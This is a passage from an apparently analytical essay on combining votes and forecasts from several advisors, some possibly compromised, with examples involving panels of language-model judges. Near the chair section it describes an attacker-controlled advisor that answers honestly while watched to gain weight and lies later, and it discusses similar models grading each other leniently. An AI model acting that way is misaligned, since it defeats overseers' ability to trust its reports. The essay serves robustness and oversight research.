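Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the theorem to evidence the decision maker cannot be sure of, such as an answer partly heard over a bad phone line. But *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem fails for people whose probabilities are imprecise, under plausible theories of how they should decide.

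If the decision maker can say only that the fifth advisor has between a 10% and 60% chance of being compromised, the advisor's accuracy is between 28% and 63%. When the other four advisors split 2–2, either answer has a 50% chance of being right. If the fifth advisor then says yes, the chance that yes is right is between 28% and 63%, and the chance that no is right is between 37% and 72%. No is the safer answer, but its worst case is 37%, so a decision maker who judges each answer by its worst case would prefer not to have asked the fifth advisor.

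### Zero and negative weights

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, points out that a voter with a negative log-odds weight can be as informative as an accurate one. A voter who is right 11.9% of the time has a weight of −2, and reversing all the voter's answers makes them right 88.1% of the time, with a weight of +2. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, mention sensors that have drifted so far out of calibration that they are reliably wrong, as has happened on spacecraft. The three researchers hope that jurors and academic reviewers are never this reliably wrong.

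In the running example, an advisor with a 50% chance of having been taken over is right 35% of the time overall. Its weight is −0.62, so its vote counts toward the opposite answer. Each of the four honest advisors has a weight of +0.85, so the reversed vote affects the decision only when those four tie. Using it to break ties makes the panel right 82.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% if the decision maker ignores the suspect and flips a coin. Once the chance of a takeover passes about 78%, the reversed vote has enough weight to overturn a 3–1 majority.

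The warning from Bai and colleagues about hostile advisors applies here. If the attacker learns that the suspect's reversed vote will break ties and starts telling the truth, every tie goes the wrong way, and the panel is right 65.2% of the time. The result is the same if the decision maker believes the suspect and the attacker lies. If the decision maker ignores the suspect, the panel is right 78.4% of the time whatever the suspect says. Giving the suspect zero weight is therefore sensible, even though it discards information.

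*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* also regards the optimal weights as problematic in practice, because a negative weight reverses somebody's vote. It proposes weights that are always positive, stay within fixed limits and contain some random error, and concludes that these can make up for almost any pattern of incompetence among voters. This is more reassuring for a large electorate than for a panel of five, because Condorcet's theorem is about what happens as a group grows.

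### When every vote has to count equally

Good's argument applies when a decision maker can use each report as they see fit, but often they can't. A committee's rules may give each member one vote, or a program may return only the majority's answer. The verdict of four advisors can't be worked out from the verdict of all five, so Blackwell's theorem no longer shows that the larger panel is at least as good. A person or language model that reads all the advice but can't discount a persuasive falsehood has much the same problem.

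Under equal votes, even an honest advisor who beats a coin can do harm. Strnad studies this in decentralised autonomous organisations, which run largely on software and whose members vote with tokens. If votes carry log-odds weights, adding an independent voter who is at least as good as a coin never lowers accuracy, and it raises accuracy if the newcomer could tip some division of the others. If votes count equally, two better-than-chance newcomers can make an odd-sized group worse. As before, a new pair matters only when the existing majority is one vote wide. Let A be the chance that the right answer was about to lose by one vote and B the chance that it was about to win by one. Newcomers with competences pᵢ and pⱼ then change the group's accuracy by

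pᵢpⱼA − (1−pᵢ)(1−pⱼ)B

Adding two advisors to a majority vote helps only if the product of their odds of being right is greater than B/A, where B is the probability that the existing panel is right by one vote and A is the probability that it is wrong by one vote. For five honest advisors who are each right with probability 0.7, B/A is 2.33. Two newcomers at 0.6 have odds of 1.5 each, which multiply to 2.25, so they make the panel very slightly less accurate. Two newcomers at 0.55 lower its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.4%.

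Leaving out weaker advisors can make a majority vote more accurate, even when they are honest and right more often than chance. If five members of a panel are each right with probability 0.7 and two with probability 0.55, dismissing the weaker two raises the panel's accuracy by more than two percentage points. If votes are instead weighted by the log-odds of each member being right, those two can never change the result, so dismissing them makes no difference.

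Strnad also proves that adding ever weaker voters can bring a majority's accuracy arbitrarily close to 50%, even if every voter is more accurate than a coin flip. He calls this the "flooding danger". *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that some committees may therefore have an optimal size, beyond which extra voters reduce performance. In Strnad's model, if all the voters know their own competence and want the right answer, they can avoid the problem by each casting only enough votes to match their log-odds weight, but a compromised advisor has a strong incentive to cast all its votes.

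Tests on panels of language models give some support to the idea that leaving advisors out makes up for bad weights. *Who can we trust?* (2026) had up to eight models judge chatbot replies and measured how well their combined ranking correlated with the reference scores, with 100 as a perfect match. Plain averaging scored 54.6 with all eight judges and slightly higher with four (55.3) or three (55.6). BT-σ, a method that accounts for each judge's reliability, did best with all eight, at 59.9, and fell to 58.9 with three.

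These differences are small, and the results depended heavily on which judges were on the panel. Plain averaging scored 49.8 with seven judges, well below its scores with six or eight. A variant of BT-σ that also adjusts for reliability did better with three or four judges than with all eight. Every method did much worse with two judges than with eight.

### Dropping a suspect from the panel of five

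In the running example, the five votes count equally and the decision maker has to decide whether to drop one particular suspect. If they do, the other four vote as before and a coin settles ties. The result depends on who, if anyone, has been taken over:

| Who has been taken over | Keep all five | Drop the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83.7% | 78.4% |
| The suspect | 65.2% | 78.4% |
| One of the other four | 65.2% | 56.4% |

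With four honest advisors, at least three are right 65.2% of the time, and they split evenly 26.5% of the time. A coin flip gives the right answer in half of those ties, which brings the total accuracy to 78.4%, the same as with three honest advisors. Sasahara and colleagues show that, with fair tie-breaking, any even-sized panel of equally good, independent advisors is exactly as accurate as a panel with one fewer member.

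If the other four advisors are known to be honest, the suspect's vote matters only when those four tie. Dropping the suspect means breaking the tie with a coin flip, so the decision maker should drop it exactly when it is right less than half the time. If c is the chance that the suspect has been taken over, its accuracy is 0.7 × (1−c), which falls below one half when c exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A decision maker who thinks the chance of a takeover is 20% should therefore keep the suspect.

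The probability of compromise that justifies dropping an advisor is higher for a better advisor, because leaving them out loses more accuracy if they are honest. This threshold is 44% for an advisor who would be right 90% of the time if honest, and 17% for one who would be right 60% of the time. It applies only to panels with an odd number of members. In a panel of six, the sixth honest vote adds no accuracy, so any suspicion is a reason to drop a suspect if the other five are known to be honest.

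Dropping an honest advisor by mistake lowers accuracy from 65.2% to 56.4%. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which three honest advisors remain with the captured one. They outvote it only if all three are right, which happens 34.3% of the time. If two of them are right, which happens 44.1% of the time, the vote is tied and a coin flip decides it. If the decision maker knows that one of the five has been taken over, but not which, dropping the captured advisor raises accuracy by 13.2 points and dropping an honest one lowers it by 8.8. Exclusion therefore helps only if the accusation is right more than 40% of the time. An advisor picked at random would be the captured one only 20% of the time, so dropping one at random lowers accuracy from 65.2% to 60.8%.

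Usually, the decision maker will not be sure that anyone has been taken over. Let s be the chance that the suspect has been, o the chance that one of the others has been, and n the chance that nobody has. Dropping the suspect pays when

13.2s > 8.8o + 5.3n

To leave an advisor out, a decision maker therefore needs to be at least 29% to 40% confident in the accusation, depending on how much they also suspect the rest of the panel. A general worry that somebody may have been compromised is never enough, because it is spread evenly over all five advisors. With numerical forecasts, a decision maker can avoid accusing anyone by discarding the most extreme ones.

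### Why dissent is weak evidence

If the advisors have no track record, the decision maker may have only their votes to judge which one is compromised. Honest advisors often disagree with the rest, and this happens more often the more of them there are, so suspecting whoever disagrees can mean accusing an honest advisor.

Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often. They assume a yes-or-no question and K independent advisors, each with the same competence p. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisors are on each side, since one advisor's mistake could explain a lone dissenter. Writing q for 1−p, the probability of a visible split is

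1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that at most one advisor is right and the chance that at most one is wrong. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the first chance is negligible and the second is about 39%. The panel is therefore split on 61% of questions and unanimous on only about one in eight, although its majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. With 14 advisors who are each right 70% of the time, the panel is split on 95.3% of questions, which is more often than its majority is right (93.8%).

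A close vote is still a good reason to trust the verdict less. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when 14 advisors, each right 70% of the time, split 8–6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time. Only the two-vote lead matters, because the other twelve votes cancel out. By the same reasoning, a 3–2 verdict from five honest advisors with the same accuracy is right 70% of the time, no more often than a single advisor.

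In the running example, suppose that before the vote there is a 50% chance that an attacker has taken over one of the five advisors. If the vote is 4–1, the dissenter has a 34% chance of being the captured advisor. With a 10% chance of a takeover instead of 50%, that falls to 6%. If the vote is 3–2 and the chance of a takeover was 50%, each of the two dissenters has an 18% chance of being the captured advisor.

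Dropping a dissenter can't change the verdict it voted against, because the majority still wins without that vote. It makes the panel look more united and affects only later questions. If a takeover would persist from one question to the next, dropping the lone dissenter before the next question helps only if the chance of a takeover was above 45% before the vote.

The dissenter may even be the most reliable member of the panel. In the earlier panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the strong advisor is right four times out of five when the other two both disagree with it. Sasahara and colleagues note that one weak advisor can also regularly dissent alone. Both patterns can occur when every advisor is honest.

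Some selection schemes treat dissent as a fault anyway. *Peer Selection with Noisy Assessments* (2021), which studies how people can choose the best work from their own group, includes a scheme that counts a reviewer's minority opinions as errors. The scheme cuts the reviewer's weight to a half when the error rate reaches one threshold and to zero at another. Penalizing dissent makes more sense over many questions than over one. In the running example, an honest advisor is in the minority on 25% of questions and a captured one on 65%, a difference that is hard to see in one vote but clear after a few dozen.

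Sasahara and colleagues suggest handling dissent differently when a system shows users several AI models' answers. The system can explain how much disagreement to expect from honest models and show how the models' votes split. The researchers also recommend keeping a minority answer's warning of a serious risk visible, even when the system presents a single reconciled answer.

### When the judge of competence is fallible

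Many organisations leave the question of whom to trust to someone else. At academic conferences, a senior researcher often decides how much weight each reviewer's opinion should carry. Abramowitz and colleagues model these people as chairs who don't vote themselves, have no record of right and wrong answers, and may be poor judges. A chair with competence pⱼ estimates an advisor's competence by how often the advisor would agree with the chair. For an advisor whose true competence is pₑ, that is

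pⱼpₑ + (1−pⱼ)(1−pₑ) = ½ + 2(pⱼ−½)(pₑ−½)

The chair then puts this estimate into the log-odds formula. A chair with a competence of 0.6 estimates an advisor's competence as 0.58 when it is really 0.9, and as 0.52 when it is really 0.6. These estimates are much too close to one half, but they are in the right order and on the right side of one half, as they would be for any chair even slightly better than a coin flip.

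A chair's weights can be nearly as accurate as the optimal rule even when the chair isn't competent enough to find that rule. In the paper's example, five advisors have competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The optimal rule always follows the strongest advisor and is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 82% of the time. A chair would need a competence above 0.962 to arrive at the optimal rule. But with the weights set by a chair whose competence is 0.6, the group is still right 89.8% of the time, because the other four advisors overrule the strongest only when all four agree.

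A chair who is right less than half the time mistakes good advisors for bad ones, gives them negative weights and so reverses the panel's verdicts. In the same example, a chair who is right 40% of the time lowers the panel's accuracy to 10.2%. An attacker who controlled the chair could therefore do far more damage than one who controlled a single vote.

Abramowitz and colleagues ran simulations to find out when a chair helps. When they drew each person's competence uniformly between one half and one, five advisors voting equally were right 89.7% of the time. Adding a chair raised this to 93.6%, while adding two more advisors instead raised it to 92.9%. A second chair made practically no difference. Turning one of the original five advisors into a chair raised accuracy to 91.3%.

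When the range of competence extended below one half, setting aside a chair lowered accuracy in almost all cases, and another advisor was more useful than a chair. When competence clustered around an average, a chair helped if the average was moderately high but not if it was 0.8 or above. The simulations assume that a chair knows exactly how often each advisor would agree with it, but a real chair would have to estimate this.

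*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes an automated chair for panels of language-model judges that grade text. For each item, trained models predict how reliable each judge will be. The system keeps a fixed number of judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions. It can therefore drop a judge on one item and bring it back on the next, but this helps only if the predictions are right.

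A chair would do well against the attacker in the running example if the captured advisor had lied the whole time the chair was watching. A chair with accuracy 0.7 would give that advisor a weight of −0.85 and each honest advisor +0.32. The panel would then be wrong only if all four honest advisors were wrong, so it would be right 99.2% of the time. But the attacker could instead have the captured advisor answer correctly while the chair was watching. The chair would then give it a weight of +0.85, more than any two honest advisors combined. When it later lied, the panel would be right only if all four honest advisors were right, which happens 24% of the time.

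## When advisors' errors may be linked

Most of the accuracy figures so far assume that the advisors err independently. Doctors who read the same scan, or language models trained on the same web pages, are unlikely to err independently, and the decision maker often cannot tell how closely their errors are linked.

### A panel that sometimes thinks as one

Suppose the five honest advisors, each right 70% of the time, all repeat the same source on a fraction c of questions and err independently on the rest. The source is also right 70% of the time, and the decision maker can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Then c is the correlation between any two advisors' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. A majority of the five is right with probability 0.7c + 0.837(1−c).

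| c | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 21 is right | The 5 are unanimous | A unanimous verdict of the 5 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% | 97.4% | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | 94.6% | 25.3% | 87.3% |
| 0.2 | 81.0% | 91.9% | 33.6% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 76.8% | 83.7% | 58.5% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

A little sharing barely lowers the majority's accuracy but makes unanimous verdicts much less reliable. With c at 0.1, the majority loses 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the error rate of a unanimous verdict rises from 1.4% to 12.7%. Five independent advisors almost never all make the same mistake, so nearly every unanimous mistake comes from the shared source. A 4–1 verdict is still right 92.7% of the time in this set-up, because a dissent shows that the five were not all repeating one source. At every level of sharing in the table between 0 and 1,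 a 4–1 verdict is more reliable than a 5–0 one.

Extra advisors also help less when their errors are linked. If the advisors share a source on half of all questions, it takes twenty-one of them to match five independent ones.

Errors can be linked without copying, because some questions mislead most advisors. Suppose that 60% of questions are easy, so that each advisor is right 90% of the time, and 40% are deceptive, so that each is right only 40% of the time. Each advisor's average accuracy is still 70%, and the correlation between two advisors' errors is 0.29. A majority vote of five advisors is then right 72.2% of the time, and a vote of twenty-one only 67.0%, which is worse than a single advisor. If the same correlation came from a shared source, a vote of five would be right 79.8% of the time. The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate a vote will be.

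When an attacker has captured one of the five advisors, shared errors make the panel more accurate. The four honest advisors outvote the captured one whenever they are right together, so the panel is right on 70% of the shared-source questions, compared with 65.2% of the others. An attacker can do more harm by corrupting the shared source itself. If the advisors use that source on half of all questions, the panel's accuracy drops to 41.8%.

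### Following the best source alone

Suppose the decision maker knows how good each advisor is but knows nothing about how their errors are linked. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, look for the rule with the highest average payoff under the least favourable correlation. For a question with two possible answers and a choice between two actions, they prove that the best rule is to follow the best advisor and ignore the others.

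In one example, a health agency has to write a guideline for a Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and half have flu. Treating a Covid patient is worth 30, treating a flu patient is worth −20, and no treatment is worth 0. In one study, 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients had a cough. In another, 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients had a fever. No study has recorded both symptoms in the same patients.

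If the agency uses only cough to decide, it treats the patients who cough and earns an average of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5 per patient. If it uses only fever, it treats the patients without one, since fever points to flu, and earns an average of ½(0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 20) = 6.5 per patient. Neither average depends on how the symptoms are linked.

An agency that assumed the symptoms were independent within each disease would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. If the assumption is correct, this rule earns 8.75, slightly more than cough alone. But under the least favourable correlation it earns only 7.5. To see that no cleverer rule can guarantee more than 8.5, consider a population with these symptoms:

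| | Cough only | Both | Fever only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid patients | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Flu patients | 10% | 40% | 50% | 0% |

These numbers agree with both studies. Someone who knew the whole table would treat the patients in the first two columns but not those in the third. This is the cough rule, and it earns 8.5. The agency can't exclude this population, so 8.5 is the most any rule can guarantee.

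The general proof works the same way. Any rule for a two-way choice can be described by two numbers, the chance of treating a Covid patient and the chance of treating a flu patient. Each source makes certain pairs of numbers possible, and on a graph these pairs fill a polygon. De Oliveira and colleagues show that there is always a way to link the sources so that someone who sees all of them gains only the points between the polygons. A decision maker could reach those points anyway by choosing at random which source to follow. The average payoff is a weighted sum of the two numbers, so its maximum lies at a corner of the enlarged shape. Every such corner belongs to one of the original polygons, so one source is enough. If that source is strictly the best and no signal rules out either answer, every rule that uses another source has a worse guarantee.

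This doesn't contradict Good's theorem about free evidence, which applies only when the decision maker knows how likely each combination of reports is. But it changes the case for committees. If three advisors with competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 err independently, their majority vote is correct 82.6% of the time, against 80% for the best member alone. If the correlation between their errors is unknown, the majority could be right as little as 60% of the time, while the best member is still right 80% of the time.

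The theorem also covers a decision maker who is unsure how accurate the sources are. They should follow the source with the highest worst-case accuracy. But if every advisor might be compromised, all of them might be no better than a coin flip, so the guarantee is only 50%. To guarantee more, the decision maker needs a limit on how many advisors can be compromised at once.

### More than one decision

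With more than two actions, ignoring all but one source can waste information. In the second version of the example, the agency also has a flu treatment, with a payoff of 30 for a flu patient and -20 for a Covid patient. A patient can have both treatments, and the payoffs add up. Using cough alone to decide on both treatments guarantees an average payoff of 8.5 from the Covid treatment and 6.5 from the flu treatment, or 15 in total. Using fever alone also guarantees 15, with the two figures swapped. If the agency uses cough to decide on the Covid treatment and fever to decide on the flu treatment, it gets an average of 8.5 from each, or 17 in total. The link between the symptoms doesn't affect this total, because the average payoff from each treatment depends on only one symptom.

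Under this rule, patients with neither symptom get no treatment, although giving them both treatments would be worth 10 whichever disease they had. The least favourable population has no such patients, so the guarantee is 17 whether or not they are treated. An agency that expects such patients should give them both treatments.

The method also works when the payoffs don't obviously split. Suppose the agency has to choose one of three treatments:

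| | Conservative | Intermediate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid patient | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Flu patient | 0 | −20 | −50 |

De Oliveira and colleagues split the choice of treatment into two steps, from conservative to intermediate and from intermediate to aggressive. Cough is the better guide to the first step and fever to the second. Patients with only a cough get the aggressive treatment, those with only a fever get the conservative one, and the rest get the intermediate one. This rule guarantees 12, while using either symptom alone guarantees 10.

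For a question with two possible answers and n actions, the decision maker never needs more than n−1 sources, however many are available. Even a source that is good at every step does not improve the guarantee unless it is the best at one of them.

When a question has three or more possible answers, a decision maker may need several sources even to choose between two actions. In one of the paper's examples, each of two sources, used alone, leads to the same action whatever it reports, for a payoff of 1.1. Used together, they reveal the truth and guarantee a payoff of 2. A decision maker who asked only for recommendations would hear the same one from both sources and would not learn the truth, so on such questions it can help to ask advisors for their evidence.

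### When all the advisors look alike

*A Random Dictator Is All You Need*, by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, studies yes-or-no decisions in which all advisors are equally good and the decision maker knows how accurate they are but not how their errors are linked. It shows that following one advisor picked at random always gives the best guarantee in this case.

For the five advisors at 70%, this rule is right 70% of the time, however their errors are correlated. A majority vote can do worse. Suppose all five advisors are right on half of the questions and only two are right on each of the rest, with every possible pair equally common. Each advisor is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right on only half of the questions.

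Someone who knew about this pattern would accept every unanimous verdict, reverse every 3–2 verdict and never be wrong. Measured against that person, majority voting has a regret of 50 percentage points and the random choice has a regret of 30. The random choice is right 70% of the time however the advisors' errors are linked, so its regret can never exceed 30 points. Arieli and colleagues prove that with enough advisors, it is the only rule that minimizes worst-case regret. With only two advisors, another rule can have lower regret.

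If one of the five advisors may be compromised, choosing at random is also safer than always following the same one, because an attacker who captures one advisor controls only a fifth of the decisions instead of possibly all of them.

### What an expert guarantees

Lundberg, in *The Importance of Expertise in Group Decisions*, compares groups that know how their members' errors are linked with groups that ignore the links. A group that knows can always fall back on its best member, so it does at least as well as that member. Let p be the competence of the best member, F the chance that the group ends up believing the wrong answer and E the chance that it ends up at even odds and has to flip a coin. Then

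F + ½E ≤ 1 − p

Lundberg's two bounds follow from this. The chance of a false belief is at most 1−p, and the chance of learning nothing is at most 2(1−p). With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the bounds are 10% and 20%, regardless of the group's size or the correlation.

A group that ignores the links has no such protection. If an expert who is right 90% of the time is joined by two advisors who are each right 60% of the time and always agree, a majority vote is right 60% of the time, because the pair outvotes the expert whenever they differ. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the advisor's accuracy raises the number of such advisors needed to outweigh the expert from two to six, but if all six repeat one opinion, the weighted vote is also right 60% of the time.

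Making a group larger may do little for its accuracy, even if the group handles its evidence perfectly. Lundberg constructs a case in which every member is informative and no two have identical information, yet any disagreement among them leaves the odds exactly even. If each member is right 70% of the time, a very large group of this kind can reach the right answer 40% of the time, even odds 60% of the time and the wrong answer almost never. If it flips a coin in the even cases, it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single member.

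Links between advisors' errors can also be a great help if the decision maker knows about them. For example, three advisors might each be right on only a third of a set of yes-or-no questions, with exactly one of them right on each question. The majority would then always be wrong, and a decision maker who knew this could get every answer right by siding with the lone dissenter.

### What the worst case gives up

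A rule that guards against every possible correlation may give up accuracy unnecessarily. If the five advisors share a source on a fifth of all questions, following one of them is right 70% of the time, while a majority vote is right 81% of the time. But in the Covid example, the loss from ignoring fever is only 0.25 if the symptoms are independent. The loss is large when the advisors are about equally accurate, which is also when voting helps most.

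*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* compares correlated and independent information for two forecasters who each report a probability, scored by squared error. If any correlation is possible, the lowest worst-case regret is 0.25, which a rule can achieve by ignoring both forecasts and always answering 50%. If the forecasters' information is independent given the truth, a simple formula that adds up weighted log-odds keeps regret below 0.0226. The gap arises because the right conclusion depends on how the forecasters' evidence is related. For example, if yes and no are equally likely beforehand and both forecasters say 70%, the right conclusion is 70% if they saw the same evidence and 84.5% if they saw independent evidence, but it could be almost anything under stranger correlations.

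The decision maker can often estimate how closely advisors' errors are linked without knowing the correct answers. Two independent advisors who are each right 70% of the time give the same answer on 58% of questions, since both are right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. If their errors have correlation c, they agree on 58% + 42% × c. A few hundred past questions therefore give a usable estimate of c, as long as the 70% figure is correct. If every pair among the five advisors is uncorrelated, a majority vote is right at least 70% of the time, compared with a guarantee of 50% when the correlations are unknown. With a correlation of 0.2 in every pair, the guarantee is 56%. Even the 70% guarantee is well below the 83.7% for fully independent advisors, because errors that are uncorrelated in pairs can still be linked across three or more advisors.

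Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, also use the pattern of reports. They assume that each forecaster is calibrated, so it rains on about a third of the days when a forecaster gives a 1/3 chance of rain. In their example, the first forecaster gives a chance of 1/3 for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. The second gives 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. In the middle third, both forecasts are 1/3, so their average is also 1/3, but it can't rain at all then. Because the second forecaster is calibrated, it rains on two-thirds of the days in the first third. The first forecaster's 1/3 has to be correct on average over the first and middle thirds together, which leaves no rain for the middle.

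Someone who prepares for rain whenever it is more likely than not chooses correctly on 78% of days using both forecasts, and on 67% using either one alone. In general, Guo and colleagues show that the best guarantee from perfectly calibrated forecasts is at least as good as following the best single forecaster, and that a decision maker can learn to achieve it from the forecasts alone if their pattern is stable over time. Any improvement over the best forecaster comes from observing how often each combination of forecasts occurs. However, the method requires every forecaster to be calibrated, and there is no reason to expect this of a compromised one.

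Partial knowledge of the links also helps in a simpler way. If doctors understand how X-ray and MRI results are correlated but not how either relates to a new genetic test, de Oliveira and colleagues' theorem lets them treat the two scans as one combined source and compare it with the genetic test. This works only if the groups of sources don't overlap. Knowing only that all the advisors draw on some common source rules nothing out, because a common source can produce any correlation.

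### Asking advisors to predict each other

A decision maker who can't measure how advisors' errors are linked might ask each advisor to predict what the others will say. The best-known method is the "surprisingly popular" rule of Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), which picks the answer that gets more votes than the advisors predicted. Suppose 80% of a crowd believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but only 80% choose it, so the rule correctly rejects it. This works because the people who know the right answer also expect many others to get it wrong.

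With two advisors, the benefit of asking each to predict the other's advice depends on how their information is linked. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) shows that if any correlation is possible, these predictions don't help. The lowest worst-case regret is 50 percentage points of accuracy with or without them, and always following the first advisor achieves it. If the advisors' information is independent given the truth, following whichever advisor better predicts the other cuts the regret to 33 points, compared with 50 for any non-random rule without predictions. But flipping a coin when the advisors disagree cuts it to 25 points without predictions, and no rule that uses them does better. The predictions therefore help most when the decision maker won't randomise.

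Language models have gained little accuracy from this approach. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items and tried several rules based on their predictions of each other's answers. All the rules were about one point less accurate than a majority vote. Their confidence estimates had calibration errors 21% to 32% lower, so the predictions may be more useful for deciding when to trust a verdict than for choosing one.

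A small panel also gives one dishonest advisor a lot of influence over the surprisingly popular rule. Suppose four of five advisors say yes and on average expect more than 75% of the panel to agree. The fifth can overturn their verdict by saying no and predicting 100% support for yes. That pushes the average predicted support for yes above the actual 80%, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

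### How closely language models' errors match

On multiple-choice questions, errors can be linked in two ways. Models may fail on the same questions, and when they fail they may give the same wrong answer. The second matters because a wrong answer often wins a vote when models share it, but rarely when their wrong answers are scattered.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. On the second set, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to this rate, and a shared architecture added about 8.

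More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors. In the set of 71 models, the paper's regression implies about 74% agreement on errors for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A panel of the best models from different companies may therefore be less varied than it seems.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance:

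κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher scores mean that they share more mistakes. The measure uses each model's full set of probabilities over the options, so identical models score 1 only if they are always certain of their answers. Among 130 models tested on two sets of hard reasoning and knowledge questions, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the team compared only models from different developers.

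In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether voting still helps when models' errors are linked. They asked five open-weight models, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. None of the five voting rules they tested, some of which weighted votes by the models' stated confidence, consistently beat a single answer. On the questions about future events, all five rules did about as well as chance. On a separate set of mathematics problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

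The evidence on voting is limited. Each question received 125 votes, but there were only 100 questions in each of three categories and 35 in the expert category. On those 35, the individual models were right between 10% and 28% of the time, so voting could be expected to reduce accuracy. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the surprisingly popular rule on these questions. The main text says that doing the opposite of what the rule recommends was right 80% of the time, while an appendix reports large gains from using the rule.

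In a more surprising test with no right answers, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a chance-corrected score of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so models may have common habits that persist even when they know different facts. Letting models talk to each other may not help. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), which tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, found that some groups reached confident agreement on false claims.

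Today's best models are much stronger than any in these studies. If similarity has kept rising with accuracy, their errors are more closely linked than these figures suggest. Finding out whether it has would require measuring similarity in current models.

Linked errors also distort the records that decision makers use to set weights. The chairs in the previous section judged advisors by how often the advisors agreed with them, which works only if the chairs' errors are independent of the advisors'. A model that grades another will mark a mistake as correct if it makes the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the smaller model scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine judges, models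 more similar to the judge received higher grades, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers before relying on the grades.

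## Rules that cap one advisor's influence

A decision maker who doesn't know which advisor is compromised can choose a rule that limits the influence of each one. Suppose five engineers put the chance that a bridge will have to close this year at 0.05, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68. The mean is 0.52. The median, or middle value, is 0.62. The trimmed mean with k = 1 leaves out the lowest and highest reports and averages the other three, giving 0.623.

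The low report pulls the mean well below the other four engineers' estimates but hardly affects the median or the trimmed mean. If the first engineer is hostile and can report any probability, they can move the mean anywhere from 0.51 to 0.71, but the median only between 0.62 and 0.65 and the trimmed mean only between 0.623 and 0.65. Because trimming removes a report from each end, the decision maker doesn't have to guess whether an attacker is trying to raise or lower the result.

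The protection is weaker when the honest advisors disagree. If four honest reports are 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, a hostile fifth advisor can set the median anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, because a low report makes 0.3 the middle value and a high report makes it 0.7. The same attacker can move the mean and the trimmed mean only between 0.4 and 0.6. With yes-or-no votes, counted as 1 and 0, the median is the majority verdict, so an attacker decides the result when the honest advisors are evenly split.

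### Why honest advisors must be in the majority

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of the reports an attacker must control to push the result as far as they like. For the mean of five estimates, it is one in five, because a single extreme report can move the average by any amount. For a trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest reports, the attacker needs k+1 reports. For the median of five, they need three.

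Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so for them it is more useful to ask whether the result stays within the range of the honest reports. The trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest reports, always does if at most k reports are false. If a false report higher than every honest one survived the trimming, the k reports dropped from the top would be at least as high, so they would also be false. That would make k+1 false reports, which exceeds the limit of k. The same argument applies to false reports lower than every honest one.

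No rule based only on the reports can protect the decision maker when half the advisors are hostile. If two of four advisors say 0.9 and the other two say 0.1, the decision maker sees the same four numbers whichever pair is honest. To break the tie, the decision maker needs outside knowledge, such as a track record or one advisor they already trust.

### When the outlier is right

A cap on influence applies to every advisor, including one who knows something the others don't. Suppose the engineer who said 0.05 has just inspected the bridge, while the other four have only read general statistics about bridges of its age. The right forecast is 0.05, but the median is 0.62. Without the inspector, the median would be 0.635, so the inspection lowers the forecast by only 1.5 percentage points.

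If the true probability is 0.05, the median adds 0.32 to the expected squared loss and the mean adds 0.22, so the mean is better here but still bad. To get the right answer, the decision maker would have to follow the inspector alone. But a rule that followed a single report whenever it was far from the others would let any attacker control the decision by reporting an extreme number.

### The best rule against hostile votes

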